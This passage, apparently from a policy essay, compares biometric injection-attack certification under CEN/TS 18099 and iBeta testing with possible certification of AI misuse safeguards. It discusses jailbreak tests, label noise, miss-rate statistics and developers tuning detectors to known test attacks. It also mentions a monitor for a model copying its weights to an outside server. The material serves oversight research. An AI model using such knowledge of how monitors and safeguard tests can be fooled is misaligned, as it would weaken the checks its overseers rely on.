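- Europe has a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. CEN (2024) approved it for provisional use in October 2024, initially for three years. Its members are due to consider after two years whether to turn it into a full European standard.
- iBeta began testing against this specification in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post. The specification gives each attack a weight based on things like the time and expertise it requires. Virtual webcams belong to the middle level, while the highest includes changes to the core of a phone's operating system.
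- The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is a working draft on ISO's website. iBeta expects publication in 2027.
- The FIDO Alliance has added injection requirements to its own programme, as Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved* reports.
- A separate project on testing deepfake detectors is at an even earlier stage, according to ISO.

Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics were examining injection attacks in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Even if the international standard arrives on time, it will have taken about six years. AI safeguards couldn't wait that long for a standard covering a new kind of attack. Each of Anthropic's three early revisions to Fable 5's safeguards would have made a letter for the previous version out of date.

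iBeta's injection test has one feature that could suit AI better. It counts an attack as stopped if any part of the system stops it, whether or not the injection detector does the work. An AI safeguard could pass in the same way, since the main model may refuse a request that the classifier missed. But the result would then apply to the whole combination, and a buyer couldn't move the classifier to another model and assume that it would perform equally well.

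### What exists for AI safeguards

A scheme counts as certification only if it has a defined claim, a fixed test, a pass mark and an independent party who vouches for the result. Most existing schemes for AI safeguards have only some of these.

FAR.AI, which runs the AI Security Leaderboard, has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as a shared minimum set of defences that other developers already use. This makes the standard useful, because a developer can't easily argue that the defences are impractical. But meeting the standard doesn't by itself show that the defences work. A developer could install a biology classifier to satisfy the requirement and still set the threshold so high that the classifier catches almost nothing.

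MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, has released version 0.5 of a test for jailbreaks. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the test's main measure, the "resilience gap", which is how much less safely a model behaves under attack. Different models can be compared on this test, but certifying one also requires deciding how small the gap has to be.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out core principles for testing defences against misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work or how they compare between models, and makes seven recommendations. Both documents propose how to test safeguards, a step that comes before certification.

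Since late 2026, outside evaluators have also been embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator inside a company can in principle examine details missing from a laboratory letter, such as how the thresholds changed last week or what the monitors do in a new product. This kind of inspection could be more informative than a certificate, but it would become certification only if the evaluators applied the same test and pass mark to every company.

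The UK's Online Safety Act comes closest to official certification. It allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require online platforms to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, a detector has to meet minimum accuracy standards that the government approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. This would be full certification, but only for two categories that the law defines in detail. It wouldn't measure how well a chatbot's classifier detects requests for help with a cyberattack.

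Outside testers of AI models also lack the protections that an accredited laboratory has. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing what they find, and usage policies that forbid requests testers need to make. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both write from experience but also have an interest in better access. Biometric testing isn't fully open either, because iBeta publishes a letter only if the vendor agrees, and a list of letters doesn't show how many products failed.

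### Are narrow claims easier to certify?

A tester has to decide whether the detector was right about each item. This is simple for a mask the tester made and usually possible for a listed chemical weapon, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an item is "harmful content".

Even small disagreements over labels can invalidate a strict test. Suppose 1% of the items a laboratory labels as harmful are really harmless. In a test with 900 attacks, a perfect detector would correctly let nine through, and these would be counted as misses. It would fail iBeta's Level 1, while a detector that had learned the laboratory's mistakes would pass.

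Vaguely defined targets cause more trouble when testers try to beat the detector, because their attempts tend to drift towards cases where it's unclear whether the detector made a mistake. A monitor for "deception" would be much harder to certify than one for "copies the model's weights to an outside server", because a tester can check whether the weights were copied.

Narrow claims are easier to certify, but general detectors can be certified for narrow claims too. A laboratory could test a general guard model on biological weapons alone and certify it for that, just as it would a specialist. For wider coverage, it could issue a separate certificate for each harm.

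The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of harms and languages, though. To show a miss rate below 0.2% for one harm, a laboratory needs 1,500 independent attacks without a miss. For the 15 categories in the GuardZoo benchmark, it would need 22,500, and for a separate figure in each of 14 languages, 315,000. Running that many prompts is easy, but making them independent is hard, because 1,500 requests wrapped in the same jailbreak are closer to one trial than to 1,500.

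Specialists are also easier to keep certified. Retraining a biology specialist affects only the biology certificate, while retraining a general detector means repeating all 15 tests. A developer might then put off a fix that would improve safety because it doesn't want to lose its certificates.

Narrow certificates, like specialist detectors, leave gaps between the harms they cover. Buyers may also read "certified for biological weapons" as "safe". A certificate would be more useful if it listed the main harms the test didn't cover.

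For text, the 3/n rule is also limited because it assumes that attackers won't look for whatever the test missed. A certificate for an AI safeguard should therefore also record how hard the testers tried. iBeta's levels already do this by specifying time, skill and materials. An AI version could specify hours of expert work, a computing budget and what the testers knew about the classifier. For example, testers who had read the classifier's rules could report that they found no universal jailbreak in 100 hours of work, which would be a fairly clear claim that another laboratory could check.

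### Tuning to the test

Once a certificate affects sales, developers have a reason to concentrate on the attacks in the test. Suppose a detector misses 1% of all attacks and must catch all 900 attacks in a test to pass. It has almost no chance of passing. Its developer then retrains it on the types of attack that the laboratory uses. It now misses only 0.01% of those attacks but 5% of all others. The retrained detector has a 91% chance of passing on its first attempt, but attackers who use other types of attack succeed five times as often as before.

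iBeta's clients can't choose the attacks, but they can predict many of them. The laboratory keeps the types as uniform as possible so that it treats all vendors equally, and its own guide gives photos, paper masks and latex masks as typical examples. NIST withheld the attack types from developers in its 2023 trial to discourage this kind of tuning. Fairness and secrecy pull in different directions here, since a vendor that fails a secret test may not learn what to fix.

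Some tuning to the test is welcome. Attacks with printed photos are cheap and need no skill, so every product should stop them, and a test that forces vendors to do so protects many people. The system that missed 88% of printouts and screen replays in Homeland Security's earlier programme would have been very unlikely to pass Level 1 at the same settings.

Keeping a test secret is harder with AI models. NIST could keep its images private because it ran the software itself, but a commercial chatbot usually runs on its developer's servers, where the developer could log every prompt a tester sends. A secret set of attacks may stay secret for only one round of testing. A laboratory would have to write new attacks each time, or run the model and its classifiers somewhere the developer can't see the prompts.

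A laboratory could also measure tuning directly by publishing some of its attack types in advance, holding back others of similar difficulty, and reporting the two miss rates separately. If a detector missed 0.1% of the attacks of published types and 10% of the others, a buyer would know that the developer had prepared for the test.
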